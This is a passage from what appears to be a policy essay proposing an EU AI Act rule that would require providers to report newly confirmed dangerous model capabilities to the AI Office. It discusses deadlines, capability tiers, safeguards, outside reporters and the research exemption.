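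| Start of the deadline | A second test confirms the result, or 14 days pass after the first | First result on 7 June, confirmed on 11 June |
| Deadline | Five days | 16 June |
| Content | The ability, who has access, and the safeguards, but no attack code | The provider can supply all of it |

Under this rule, the AI Office would have had at least two weeks' warning before the hospital attack in July. If the provider had put off the second test, the deadline would have been 26 June. The warning might not have saved the patient, because the software's makers would have had to write a fix and the hospital would have had to install it, which can take months. Restricting the model would have been faster, and the provider could have done that without telling anyone.

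The second row is the most difficult because providers that define their own tiers have a reason to define them in their own favor, and a provider that hasn't signed the Code may have given the Office no tiers. It would be better to let the Commission set and revise the tiers, as it already can with the thresholds for classifying models, because tiers written into the Act would soon be out of date.

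The sketch deliberately leaves safeguards out of the conditions for a notice. If a notice were due only when safeguards were inadequate, the provider would be deciding for itself what the Office would want to check. The testers in June may have switched the safeguards off, and the provider may sincerely believe that customers can't get round them. It can explain this in the notice. The drawback is that the Office would receive some notices about well-contained abilities.

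Outsiders may also notice a capability before the provider does. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that, in the United States, the aviation regulator's systems captured 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. A reporting duty on providers would work better if independent evaluators and business customers could also send notices to the AI Office.

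The rule would not cover the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026, because the models that found them had not been released. Those findings may be more dangerous than anything in the June example. Covering them would also mean changing the exemption for research and testing in Article 2(8), and companies would then have to report on experiments with models they might never sell.
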